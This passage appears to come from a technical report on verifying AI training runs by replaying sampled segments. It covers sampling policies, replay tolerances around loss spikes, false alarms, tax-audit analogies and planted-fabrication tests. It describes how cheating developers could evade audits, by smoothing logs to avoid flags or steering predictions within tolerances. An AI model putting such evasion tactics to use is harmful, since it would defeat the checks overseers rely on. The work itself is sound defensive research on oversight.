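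Repeated searches do become a problem when several verifiers draw separately, as the committee members in *SEDULity* do. Suppose five verifiers each replay ten segments, chosen independently. They cover 49 different segments on average if they all draw from the whole run of 1,000, but only 41 if they all draw from the 100 flagged segments, where nine of the 50 replays are duplicates. Verifiers can avoid this by taking their segments from one shared list. If the rules forbid that, favoring the flagged segments less strongly reduces the overlap.

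Steep weights are much safer when a cheater can't move the fraud elsewhere. *Trusting What You Cannot See* gives a fine-tuning example in which the client has already hashed the dataset. The system divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. A provider who substitutes poisoned data must alter the blocks where data enters the model, so the client knows which blocks to check. The paper calculates that if the provider replaces 10% of the data, checking 20% of all blocks uniformly gives a 36% chance of detection. Checking only input blocks raises the chance to 98%, even at half the sampling rate. Weights based on a suspicion score computed from the training log are less safe, because the cheater can usually choose a segment with a low score or make one look ordinary.

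### A published mix and its results

Xia and colleagues' replay scheme is the only one discussed so far that specifies a mixture whose performance has been measured. Their auditor flags the top 15% of steps by score and draws 80% of the sample from them. It draws the other 20% uniformly from all steps not yet selected, including the remaining flagged ones. With this 80/20 split, the chance of catching the adaptive cheater in the worked example is 10%, a quarter of the chance under uniform selection.

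Their fine-tuning experiments show similar extremes in real logs. The auditor draws ten samples from a run of 200 steps, eight from the 30 highest-ranked steps, which are flagged, and two from the rest. In each run with altered learning rates, three of the five faults were flagged, so the auditor had a 64% chance of picking at least one fault directly, compared with 23% under uniform sampling. In the runs with five skipped updates, the chance was 5% when none of the five was flagged and 30% when one was.

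By their formula, drawing five samples from the flagged group and five from the remaining steps would give a 50% chance of picking an altered learning rate and a 12% chance of picking a skipped update that has no flag. Compared with the 80/20 split, that is 14 percentage points lower in the favourable case (the altered learning rate) and 7 points higher in the unfavourable one (the skipped update). The even split therefore does better on average if the unfavourable case is more than about twice as likely as the favourable one. That condition doesn't seem hard to meet if the adversary can smooth the log.

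Xia and colleagues tested smoothing only by editing a finished log. They replaced the reported values at the faulty steps with ordinary-looking ones and ranked the steps again. None of the faulty steps remained in the flagged group. The auditor would then need 92 samples for a 90% chance of picking one of the five faulty steps, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. No simulated provider adjusted its behaviour during training, and they left adaptive manipulation of the log to further work.

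The auditor also has to choose how many steps to flag. Xia and colleagues simulated scores that ranked nearly every fault near the top. With five faulty steps among 200, the auditor needed 13 samples for a 90% chance of finding at least one when the flagged group held 30 steps, but only three when it held ten. A smaller group makes good scores more useful because it contains fewer steps without faults. But it also leaves out more faults when the scores are only moderately good, as real scores often were. For example, the 30-step group missed two of the five altered learning rates in every run.

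The three-sample audit also shows a problem with setting the mix as a percentage. The rule rounds the flagged part up, so with fewer than five samples the uniform part becomes zero, and so does the floor. Xia and colleagues note that rounding can do this at small budgets. An inspector can avoid this by setting the uniform part to a fixed number of replays and taking any budget cut from the flagged part.

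*SciCheck* uses statistical checks that can reject a run outright, but it draws all the segments to replay uniformly, whatever the checks show. Smoothing the log gets a cheater past the checks but doesn't make any fabricated segment less likely to be replayed. The verifier keeps the full guarantee of uniform selection but can't target segments that look wrong. This suits checks that can prove cheating by themselves, such as the hash comparisons and the limit on weight movement described earlier. A loss spike proves nothing until someone replays the segment, so a mixed draw makes better use of that information.

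### Drawing a mixed sample

The procedure below splits the replays evenly, with 25 chosen uniformly and 25 chosen from flagged segments. The uniform replays are drawn from all 1,000 segments, which makes the floor easy to state and check.

1. Before training starts, the inspector fixes the score formula, the threshold for a flag, the number of replays of each kind and the rule for what happens after a failure.
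2. The developer trains the model and commits to the complete log.
3. The inspector computes the scores from the committed log and lists the flagged segments.
4. The two sides generate a seed that neither could predict before the commitment, and a program expands it into two separate random lists.
5. From the first list, the inspector draws 25 different segments out of all 1,000.
6. From the second list, the inspector draws 25 more from the flagged segments that aren't yet in the sample, each with the same probability.
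7. The inspector publishes the seed and the sample so that others can repeat the draw.

On average, two or three of the uniform replays fall on flagged segments, so the inspector replays slightly more flagged segments than in the table of splits. This raises the chance of catching the crude cheater to about 93% and lowers the chance of catching the adaptive cheater to 22.5%.

Fixing the formula beforehand protects both the inspector and the developer. An inspector who could adjust the threshold after seeing the log might keep adjusting it until a particular segment was flagged, and the developer could fairly object. The formula still has to allow for honest changes in the training plan. For instance, it can require the comparison window to restart at each declared change of data, so nobody has to know in advance when those changes will happen.

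Xia and colleagues draw the flagged segments first. Drawing the uniform segments first instead makes them a simple random sample of the entire run, which the inspector can analyse separately from the flagged ones. If the inspector also replays the uniform segments first, an audit that runs out of time or money still has its floor.

The inspector should publish the floor. A developer can then calculate its minimum risk for any amount of cheating, which is 22.5% for ten false segments and 73% for 50. These minimums hold even if the developer knows every other detail of the policy, so publishing the floor does not weaken the guarantee. It also leaves the developer less to gain from guessing the rest of the policy.

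The developer would soon work out the split and the score formula from the replays anyway, so only the seed has to stay secret, and only until the developer has committed to the log. An inspector may also keep an extra test secret, as long as the floor doesn't rely on it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* lets the client use any sampling strategy, uniform or biased, and requires only that the provider commit before it can see the client's choices. The paper recommends that the client wait until training ends to start checking. If the client starts earlier, the provider can see which parts it checks and tamper with others. A client that has to start early should change strategies often, and sample uniformly when it doesn't want to reveal which parts of the run it would rather check.

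Saving storage is still one reason to start selecting segments before training ends. In SciCheck, the developer commits to one epoch at a time, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. This reduces checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The paper acknowledges that this has a weakness when the total number of draws is fixed. If the verifier has 50 replays for the whole run and the developer has already seen all 50 draws, the developer can safely fabricate the rest of the training. The verifier can prevent this by setting a separate number of replays for each epoch. It must then use a threshold to flag segments, because it can't rank the segments of the whole run until the run has finished.

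### After a failed replay

A single failure may be enough for a customer to refuse a contractor's work. A regulator usually needs to know more, including whether the failure is real and how much of the run is false. An inspector can check whether the failure is real by having a second team repeat the replay, or by repeating it on a second set of machines, much as the committee members in *SEDULity* recheck one another's findings.

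Once a second replay has confirmed the failure, the inspector should replay more segments, starting with those next to the failed one. A cheater who bridges the gap between two models with ten small steps has to put those steps in consecutive segments. If the uniform draw hits any of them, the inspector can work outwards in both directions until a segment passes on each side. This takes 11 more replays and exposes the other nine steps.

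Scattered fabrications are harder to find. If one of the 50 replays has failed and nine false segments remain among the other 950, the inspector would need more than 200 further uniform replays for a 90% chance of finding another. It may take less computing to study the failed segment first. If the replay shows that the developer trained on undeclared data, for example, the inspector can look for other segments with the same pattern of weight changes and replay those. The inspector has more freedom at this stage because the guarantee concerned finding the first fabrication, which the audit has already done.

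The extension should still include some new uniform replays, which the inspector picks by continuing down the first random list. Otherwise the inspector would find only fabrications that resemble the one already caught, and a developer who cheated in two ways might have to account for only one.

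## Replaying unusual segments without false accusations

A mixed draw assigns many of its replays to flagged segments, which may also be the segments where honest training is hardest to reproduce. If so, an inspector who applies the same tolerance to every segment will tend to accuse developers whose runs were unstable, whether or not they cheated.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the rounding of graphics chips (GPUs), notes that results can differ between types of chip, and even on one chip when software schedules the work differently. The differences appear almost at once. In *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, the losses of reruns with the same random seed differed by about 0.00001 at the second step.

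Such a difference matters only if it grows. One that grows by 1% a step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps, while one that grows by 10% a step is almost 14,000 times as large. Differences should grow faster where training is unstable, because a tiny change in the weights then produces a large change in the next gradient. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge early in training, and that this sensitivity faded quickly. The first segments of a run may therefore need a wider tolerance even if nothing in the log looks odd.

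After a restart, the job may resume on different chips, with updated software or with its data in a new order. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that text generated by a finished model always matched across runs on the same type of GPU but never matched between Nvidia's A100 and H100. The data order can also change for good reasons. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a 300-billion-weight model whose developers skip the update when they detect a loss spike and mix that batch's data into later batches at random. An inspector who replayed the original order would not be repeating the actual training.

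Spikes and restarts also tend to occur together, because monitoring systems such as the one in *K2-V2* roll a run back after a severe spike. A single segment can therefore contain both an instability and a change of machines.

### What reruns around loss spikes show

Jia and colleagues measured replay error as the distance between the replayed and original weights, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. Replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.1%, while repeating the whole CIFAR-10 run gave 96%. When they replayed 12 steps at a time at different learning rates, the error rose markedly only at a learning rate of 1. They suggest that training was unstable at that rate, so a tiny difference led to distinct weights within a few steps. This supports the idea that instability makes replay less accurate, but the experiments used small image models and didn't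 test loss spikes.

The largest run in *K2-Horizon* comes closer to a test, because its engineers repeatedly resumed from saved checkpoints, much as an inspector would. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 many times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked, starting between steps 199,538 and 199,542. The spike was therefore largely reproducible, but its timing varied by a few steps. If a segment ended during such a spike, two honest executions could end with quite different weights.

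When the team rolled back further, to step 196,000, training passed the same point without a spike. An earlier, much wider spike, which had kept the loss above 2 for 151 steps, also didn't reappear when the team resumed from about 2,100 steps before it. *K2-Horizon* doesn't establish whether rounding or some change at the restart made the difference. Either way, this is a reason to keep segments short. With 250 steps between checkpoints, a replay would probably reproduce the original spike, but with 5,000 it might miss the spike and cause an honest developer to fail the check.

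*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) helps explain why a spike recurs from a nearby checkpoint. In its experiments, returning to an earlier optimizer state and skipping the batch that had set off the spike did not prevent more spikes. The paper concludes that the instability lies in the weights and optimizer state, which a checkpoint preserves. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces one kind of recurring spike to rounding. Low-precision arithmetic loses small numbers when it adds them to large ones, and in the paper's derivation these losses push the weights steadily in one direction. An inspector who replayed at higher precision might not see the spike, so the replay has to use the declared precision.

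None of these works directly compares replay mismatch in spiking and ordinary segments. Some unusual segments are probably harder to reproduce, but how much harder is unknown.

### A tolerance measured on ten types of GPU

*OVIG*, a fine-tuning audit, provides the most detailed measurements of honest replay noise. The model's owner publishes the data, settings and tolerance before training. After the provider has committed to its checkpoints, intervals are drawn at random and a committee replays them.

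After replaying an interval, a committee member calculates one gradient from the replay's closing weights and another from the provider's, using the same batch of data, and compares the two entry by entry. Both the absolute differences and the differences relative to each entry's size must stay within limits at 23 percentiles, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. The interval fails if any one limit is exceeded.

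OVIG set its limits by replaying honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recording the largest differences. Differences in honest training were usually larger early on and then shrank, so limits taken from the first 100 steps were loose enough for later ones. In seven tests on language, image and image-generation models, these limits rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps.

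For actual audits, OVIG triples the limits. Its developers tested the tripled limits under changed conditions. New input lengths or a different choice of trained layers caused at most one false rejection in 1,000, and swapping between three verifier GPUs caused none. Changing the dataset had the largest effect. Limits measured on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset, although the reverse swap caused no rejections.

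These rates are encouraging, but they all come from single training steps, while the segments in the worked example are 100 steps long. *OVIG* also tests altered training on intervals of up to 4,000 steps and reports no false rejections in those tests. It doesn't test runs with loss spikes, and limits taken from the smooth start of a fine-tuning job may not suit a spike late in a large run.

OVIG rejected every altered training interval in its tests. The alterations included skipped data, reused gradients, undeclared low precision and changed inputs, and the resulting differences were typically at least 700 times the limit. A provider who knew the limits also failed to steer particular predictions while staying within them.

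The same steering attack did much better against a limit on the distance between weights, which the mismatch ratio also uses. On the language model, it never succeeded with one-step intervals, but succeeded 13% of the time with 100 steps and every time with 2,000. Noise from honest training builds up over a long interval, so the distance limit has to be wider, and a single distance can't separate noise spread over all the weights from a small change aimed at a few predictions. An inspector who relies on the mismatch ratio should therefore add a gradient comparison, which needs only two more gradients per segment.

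### Setting the tolerance for unusual segments

The simplest remedy is to remove the noise. If the inspector's chips and software reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, an instability has no difference to amplify, and a segment with a spike is as easy to check as any other. Xia and colleagues got exact matches this way on matching equipment. Software can also force different chips to add in the same order. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that a library called RepOps does this. However, exactness can require much more computing and storage. *OVIG* estimates that a method based on recording the original rounding decisions needs 4.75 times as much extra computing as its own method, and over 1,000 times as much storage.

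An inspector who can't match the hardware could measure separate tolerances for early, ordinary, spiking and restarted segments. Finding enough honest examples is difficult. For each type, the inspector needs about 600 honest replays, all within the tolerance, to show with 95% confidence that it rejects at most 0.5% of honest segments. Open projects could supply some of these examples. *K2-Horizon* includes 380 public checkpoints with data and code, but for the larger models the checkpoints are usually thousands of steps apart.

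Measuring the noise in the segment itself takes less work. The inspector replays it twice, on two types of chip, and compares the replays with each other and with the log. Suppose the first replay of segment 640 differs from the log by 0.30, above the tolerance of 0.05. The second differs from the log by 0.31, and the two replays differ from each other by only 0.01. Noise of that size can't explain the mismatch with the log. If the two replays had differed by 0.28, the segment would be too unstable for either result to be strong evidence about the log.

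Widening the tolerance costs little against crude forgeries. Around segment 640, honest training moves the weights by about 2.4. If a splice puts the closing checkpoint 27 away in an unrelated direction, the replay ends about 27.1 from it, and the mismatch is

27.1 ÷ average of 2.4 and 27 = 1.84

An adaptive cheater might bridge the same gap in ten smaller steps, each 2.7 long. Even these would have mismatches of about 1.4, so a tolerance of 0.3 would still catch them all. However, that tolerance might well pass a segment in which the developer had changed only a few batches.

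*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a problem with using any single fixed tolerance when a secure processor recomputes some steps of privacy-preserving training on a GPU. A strict tolerance would abort honest runs, while a loose one would let a cheater deviate within it on step after step without failing a check. The paper proposes adding up the tolerated deviations on checked steps and counting them towards a fixed allowance. Because the provider can't tell which steps the processor will check, the total on those steps gives a high-probability limit on the total for the whole run. An inspector could keep a similar total for the uniform replays, but not for the flagged ones, which aren't representative of the run.

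The inspector also shouldn't widen the tolerance just because the log shows a spike, since the developer wrote the log. It is safer to base the tolerance on the scatter between the inspector's own replays. A developer could still make a segment unstable on purpose, for instance with a very high learning rate, so the tolerance needs a ceiling that doesn't depend on the scatter.

### Drawn but passed

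A fabricated segment can escape detection because the inspector never selects it, or because the inspector replays it and the mismatch falls within the tolerance. Selection policies affect only the first case. If a forgery always passes replay, the inspector would miss it even after replaying all 1,000 segments.

The calculations so far assume that replay exposes every fabrication it reaches. Suppose it exposes only half of them, at random. The chance that 50 uniform replays catch at least one of ten fabrications then drops from 40.3% to 22.4%, about the same as for 25 perfect replays. If all 50 replays go to flagged segments, the chance of catching the crude cheater drops less, from 99.7% to 90.3%, because those replays reach four fabrications on average and give the inspector several chances. An inspector worried about small alterations should make the comparison more sensitive before adding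 more replays.

### How often an honest run raises an alarm

A small false-rejection rate per segment adds up over an audit. If each of 50 honest replays has a 0.5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995^50 = 22%

Now suppose that 25 of the replays are of unusual segments with a false-rejection rate of 2%. This rate is an assumption, since the works above don't measure one. The chance becomes

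1 − 0.995^25 × 0.98^25 = 47%

It is 64% when all 50 replays go to unusual segments. An honest developer faces an alarm more often as the policy favours flagged segments more heavily.

*OVIG* assumes a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for a whole audit when it calculates payments and penalties. With 50 replays, the rate per interval would have to be about 1 in 10,000. The tripled limits may achieve this, but tests on 1,000 intervals at a time can't confirm it.

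One failed replay is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 10% chance that the run contains the crude cheater's ten fabrications, and replays 25 segments from the whole run and 25 flagged ones. At least one replay would fail in about 96% of runs with those fabrications, but also in 47% of honest runs, so a failure raises the 10% only to about 19%.

Requiring a segment to fail a second, independent replay makes false accusations much less likely. An honest unusual segment would fail both replays with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and the chance of a confirmed false alarm in the whole audit would be about 1%. A confirmed failure would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 91%. These figures hold only if the second replay is independent. Repeating the calculation on the same machine may reproduce the same rounding, and the reruns near step 199,538 suggest that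 an instability can also recur.

### Following up a failed replay

The inspector should first check that the replay followed the committed log, including any skipped batches, reordered data or change of software. An explanation already in the log can settle the matter, but one the developer supplies afterwards is weaker, because the developer may have looked for one that fits the failed segment.

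If the replay followed the log, the inspector can work through four steps, starting with the cheapest:

| Step | Outcome | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat on the same machine | Passes | A passing fault or a borderline result in the first replay |
| | Same mismatch | No passing fault; hardware differences still possible |
| | Very different mismatch | An unstable segment, so weak evidence either way |
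| Change to the declared hardware and software | Passes | A false rejection caused by the inspector's equipment |
| | Fails, and the replays agree with one another | The declared training doesn't lead to the logged checkpoint |
| Split the segment | Mismatch appears suddenly at one step | A splice, an altered batch or a calculation error |
| | Mismatch grows gradually | Amplified rounding, or a wrong setting throughout |
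| Replay the neighbours | Both pass | A single false segment or a one-off fault |
| | All fail from one restart to the next | An undeclared change at the restart |

Changing hardware can also reveal that one of the inspector's own machines is faulty. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a test for faulty machines that runs the same deterministic training repeatedly and compares the checkpoints. An inspector can run this test on the trusted cluster before the audit.

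To split a segment, the inspector needs saved states from inside it. *TAO* (2025), a system for settling disputes about calculations on different chips, outlines a binary search. The parties compare the middle state, move to the earlier half if their versions differ and to the later half if they match, and repeat until they reach the first bad step. A 100-step segment takes seven comparisons and about as much computing as replaying the segment once. The parties can compare hashes instead of full states only if the replay is exact, because even the smallest rounding difference changes a hash completely.

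Most developers won't have kept a state for every step. In that case, the inspector can compare the logged losses with those from the replay and look for the step where they start to diverge. This is less reliable than comparing states, because a cheater could have invented the losses.

When a group of segments between two restarts fails, the inspector should replay them once more, using the equipment or data order that the developer now says it used. If the segments then pass, the developer kept poor records but did the training it describes. The inspector can accept a different type of chip, which is harmless, but a different dataset may be what the inspector was looking for.

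The hardest case is a calculation error during the original training, because correct replays then match each other but not the log, just as they would if the log were fabricated. Such errors are a realistic possibility in large runs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* attributes 50 unexpected interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs to faulty GPU computing, and that count excludes silent errors, which leave the job running. A developer who blames such an error can support the claim by identifying the machine and letting the inspector test it, but the claim becomes less believable with each further failure that involves a different machine.

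The inspector should record failures that can't be explained as unresolved. Treating them as fabrications would punish developers for unstable training, while passing them would let cheaters hide false segments among unstable ones. A fair rule, set before the audit, would require the developer to reproduce each unresolved segment on its original hardware while the inspector watches, and would limit how many may stay unresolved. The inspector also needs to set aside computing time for this follow-up work. At the rates assumed above, an honest run produces 0.6 false alarms per audit on average. If each takes four more replays to investigate, the inspector should expect to spend two or three replays on them per audit, and far more when the developer has cheated.

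## Testing whether the selection policy works

An inspector who audits runs year after year needs to know whether suspicion scores still help find fabricated segments. Cheaters may have learned to avoid flags, or new training methods may have made honest runs trigger more flags. The uniform replays in a mixed policy provide a benchmark, but the inspector has to find many fabricated segments before the comparison is clear.

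### Uniform replays as a control

Suppose the inspector replays 25 segments drawn uniformly from the whole run and 25 drawn from the flagged group, as in the procedure described earlier. Against the crude cheater, the inspector finds an average of two fabrications in the flagged replays, or eight per 100, and 0.25 in the uniform replays, or one per 100. The ratio of these rates, 8, is the lift from drawing from the flagged group. Against the adaptive cheater, the inspector finds none in the flagged replays but still averages one per 100 in the uniform replays.

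If the flagged replays find no more fabrications per replay than the uniform ones over many audits, the scores have stopped helping. The inspector would then do better to draw those replays uniformly too. (The flags may still force cheaters to spend computing on disguise, which this comparison can't measure.)

The inspector should count only failures that an independent second replay confirms. Otherwise, at the false-rejection rates assumed earlier (2% for unusual segments and 0.5% for others), flagged replays of honest runs would fail about three times as often as uniform ones, making a useless score look good. The comparison should also exclude replays that the inspector adds after a failure, such as those of neighbouring segments, because they weren't drawn at random.

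The number of different runs the finds come from also matters. Ten false segments in one run usually reflect one developer's method of hiding them, so they provide less evidence about the scores than ten finds in ten runs.

### Estimating how much of a run is false

The inspector may also want to know how many fabrications a run contains. Simply scaling up the finds would mislead, because the policy replays flagged segments far more often than others. The remedy is to divide each find by its inclusion probability:

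estimated number of fabrications = sum over all finds of (1 ÷ inclusion probability)

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each fabrication found by the inverse of its segment's inclusion probability. In the simpler version of the even split, 25 replays come from the 100 flagged segments and 25 from the other 900. A flagged segment has an inclusion probability of 1/4, so a fabrication found there counts as four. An unflagged segment has an inclusion probability of 1/36, so a fabrication found there counts as 36. The estimate is right on average because each unflagged fabrication counts as 36 in one audit out of 36 and as zero in the rest.

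A single audit can give an estimate far from the true number of fabrications, which is ten in the worked example. An inspector who finds two flagged fabrications and no others estimates eight, but finding one more among the unflagged segments raises the estimate to 44. Against the adaptive cheater, the estimate is never ten. It is zero in 75% of audits, 36 in 22% and at least 72 in the remaining 3%.

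The table gives the standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how widely it varies from one draw to another:

| Replays of flagged and other segments | A flagged find stands for | Another find stands for | Standard deviation, crude cheater | Standard deviation, adaptive cheater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 45 | 20 | 20 | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| 15 and 35 | 6.7 | 25.7 | 9.6 | 15.6 |
| 25 and 25 | 4 | 36 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
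| 40 and 10 | 2.5 | 90 | 13.7 | 29.7 |

Increasing the flagged replays from 15 to 25 makes the estimate no steadier against the crude cheater and less steady against the adaptive one. An inspector who wants to measure fraud as well as find it therefore has a reason to keep the share of flagged replays modest.

If the inspector draws the uniform part from all 1,000 segments instead, a find in an unflagged segment represents 40 segments and a find in a flagged one represents about 3.6. This kind of estimate is impossible with top-Q selection, because most segments have an inclusion probability of zero and no find can represent them.

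When every replay passes, the estimate is zero, which is too reassuring. After 25 clean uniform replays, the inspector still can't exclude, at 95% confidence, that as many as 111 of the 1,000 segments are false, so reporting that upper limit is better than reporting zero.

### Scored and random audits at the US tax agency

Tax authorities have used targeted and random selection side by side for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does it. For ordinary audits, the agency scores returns with the Discriminant Function (DIF), which estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and is more likely to select returns with high scores. Separately, its National Research Program selects about 15,000 returns a year through a stratified random draw, and examiners check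 them almost line by line. By comparison, the agency closed roughly 626,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2022, most of them conducted by post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*.

The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to fit the DIF score. It does not use ordinary audits to fit the score. TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, argued that the results of ordinary audits should help improve the score, but the IRS disagreed. The danger of using those results naively is that a score fitted only to returns it selected would be based on no evidence about the kinds of evasion it misses.

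Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure evasion. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, in which examiners had already established what each taxpayer owed, so they could work out what audits under any selection policy would have found. They simulated each policy selecting 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, with the results available a year later. They repeated the simulation on 20 random subsets of the data.

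Their own method predicts the amount of under-reporting on each return and groups returns with similar predictions. It favours the riskier groups but draws at random within each group, so every return has a known chance of selection and the inverse-probability estimator applies. One setting controls how steeply the chance of selection rises with predicted under-reporting, and another guarantees each group a minimum chance, much like a uniform floor.

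| Policy | Unreported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus about 10% random, estimated by a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same audits, estimated from the random part alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
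| Weighted draw with inverse probabilities | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the highest predictions found the most money but gave an estimate of total evasion that was consistently wrong by about 16%. The weighted draw found almost as much money, and its estimate had almost no consistent error but varied more, with a standard deviation 1.7 times that of a fully random sample.

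These results support mixed selection as a way to both measure and catch cheating. They don't show how taxpayers would respond, because the simulated policies selected from returns that people had already filed. Evaders facing a real policy could adapt to it, and so could cheating developers.

The random part of the selection also needs protection. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) found that the IRS had drawn its original samples for tax years 2017 and 2019 at random, but that nobody had independently selected the seed numbers used to draw smaller samples from them. TIGTA also examined the selection programs and found no malicious code that would force the selection of particular taxpayers. The IRS has more recently begun using AI models to select research audits, and the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* says that the IRS's controls over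 those models don't fully follow accepted practice. If a replay inspector let a model influence the uniform draws, they would have to record every segment's inclusion probability, or the draws would no longer serve as a control.

### A risk score against tax inspectors in Senegal

Senegal's tax authority took part in a more direct comparison. Until 2018, its inspectors picked every audit target themselves. Researchers then built a risk score from two kinds of indicator. Discrepancies are mismatches between a firm's declarations and outside records, such as customs data and government contracts. Anomalies are differences between the firm and similar firms, for instance in profit margins. A suspicion score similarly compares a segment with its neighbours.

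*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), the trial's registration, lists 798 desk audits in the first year's programme, which inspectors carry out from their offices. Of the firms audited this way, 285 were selected by the score alone, 278 by inspectors alone, 33 by both, and 202 at random by a computer. The programme also had 317 full audits at firms' premises, but the authority lacked the capacity to include randomly selected firms in these.

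*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives preliminary results for the audits that inspectors started from the 2019 programme. Audits of firms the inspectors had chosen themselves ended in a demand for more tax 57% of the time, compared with 31% both for firms the score had chosen and for firms chosen at random. The researchers could see that the score did no better than chance only because they included the random group.

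The equal percentages don't settle whether the score works better than random selection, because the score's group included full audits and the random group had only desk audits. Among desk audits from 2018 to 2020, after adjusting for year, tax office and type of business, those selected by the score were 8 percentage points less likely to lead to a demand than those selected by inspectors, and those selected at random were 15 points less likely. The score therefore did about 7 points better than random selection, but inspectors had started only 300 of the score-selected desk audits and 119 of the random ones, so a gap of that size could easily be luck.

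Effort may explain part of the inspectors' advantage. They spent an average of 41 days on cases they had chosen, 19 on cases selected by score and 5 on random ones. They also started 49% of the cases selected by score in 2019, compared with 63% of their own. Their lists labelled all the other cases "New methods", so inspectors knew which cases were their own but couldn't tell those selected by score from random ones. The comparison between the score and random selection was therefore much fairer than the one between the score and the inspectors.

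The score did better where it could draw on outside records. In full audits of firms without such records, its picks were 11 points less likely than the inspectors' to lead to a demand, but where the records existed, they were about 10 points more likely. This fits the earlier preference for weight changes over reported losses. The parallel is loose, because a firm doesn't write its customs records, whereas the developer also produces the checkpoints used to calculate the weight changes.

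The later version of the study, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), reports that inspectors were 17 points less likely to carry out the audits chosen by the score, and that those audits detected 47% less evasion. It also reports that a machine-learning score would have raised detected evasion only moderately. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so the size of the effect depended on how the researchers analysed it, even in a national trial with hundreds of audits a year.

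### Why replay results may teach little

A replay inspector can copy much of this practice by reserving some draws for random selection, recording every segment's inclusion probability and hiding from investigators how each segment was selected. It should also be easier to avoid the problem in Senegal, where tax inspectors could neglect cases they disliked, because a program can replay every selected segment with the same effort.

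The inspector can't expect to find as many violations as the IRS does through random audits. In the IRS data, 47% of randomly chosen returns were wrong by at least $200, so 600 random audits would find about 280 such returns. In the worked example, 25 uniform replays of a guilty run find an average of 0.25 fabrications. At that rate, finding 280 would take more than 1,100 guilty runs. Finding even ten would take 40 guilty runs, which would mean 400 audits if one run in ten were guilty, and there may not be that many large training runs to inspect.

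There may also be no guilty runs to detect, and a policy that deters cheating is harder to evaluate because it makes them rarer. If every replay passes for five years, all developers may have been honest, or some may have disguised their fabrications well and been lucky. If all were honest, uniform and flagged replays would produce the same clean record, so the results would give the inspector no reason to prefer either.

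An inspector can use honest runs to set thresholds and tolerances, but not to learn what fabrications look like. The IRS can refit its score to thousands of returns with known errors, and Senegal's inspectors drew on their experience with real evaders. A replay inspector has no comparable record of real fabrications, so someone has to create fabrications to test the policy.

### Planting fabrications

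In a planted test, people working for the inspectorate fabricate segments and the inspector tries to find them. Published experiments have covered parts of this test. Xia and colleagues planted faults without trying to hide them, and Fang and colleagues attacked a selection rule they knew. A full test would have two teams fabricate segments in the same run, one that knows the selection rule and one that doesn't, and compare their results.

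The test could proceed as follows:

1. The organisers take an honest run and give both teams the same goal, such as training on a set amount of undeclared data or joining two separate runs.
2. The uninformed team learns how replay works, but not the score formula, the threshold or the split between flagged and uniform replays.
3. The informed team learns everything except the seed. It can score its own log as often as it likes and revise the fabrications before committing.
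4. The inspector receives both teams' logs, along with some untouched ones, without knowing which is which. They score the segments, make the draw and replay the sample as in a real audit.
5. The organisers then reveal the planted segments and replay every one of them, including those the inspector didn't draw.

Replaying all the planted segments distinguishes the fabrications that the policy missed from those that would have passed replay anyway. Once the organisers know which planted segments are flagged and which fail replay, they can also calculate the chance of detection under any split without making hundreds of practice draws.

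| What to record | From the uninformed team | From the informed team |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Share of planted segments flagged, and by which signal | The same share after disguise |
| Replay | Mismatch of each planted segment | Mismatch of each planted segment, to see whether disguise reduced it |
| Effort | Computing used to fabricate | Extra computing, failed attempts and extra false segments |
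| Side effects | Any loss in the model's performance | The same, plus any honest segments turned into decoys |

The untouched logs supply the rates of innocent flags and false rejections.

Suppose eight of the uninformed team's ten segments are flagged, but only one of the informed team's ten is, and all of these segments fail when replayed. Replaying 25 flagged segments and 25 others gives a 42% chance of catching the informed team, slightly better than the 40.3% chance under uniform selection. If the informed team had avoided its one flag, the chance would have been 25%. The value of the scores against a well-informed cheater therefore depends on whether the cheater can avoid every flag or only most of them.

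Ten planted segments are too few to show whether the informed team triggers flags less often than honest training does. Even if none of the ten is flagged, the true flag rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Honest training has a flag rate of 10% in the example, so it would take 29 planted segments with no flags to show that the team's rate is lower. This assumes the segments are independent, but one team will tend to reuse a method that works, so several teams with a few segments each would give better evidence than one team with many.

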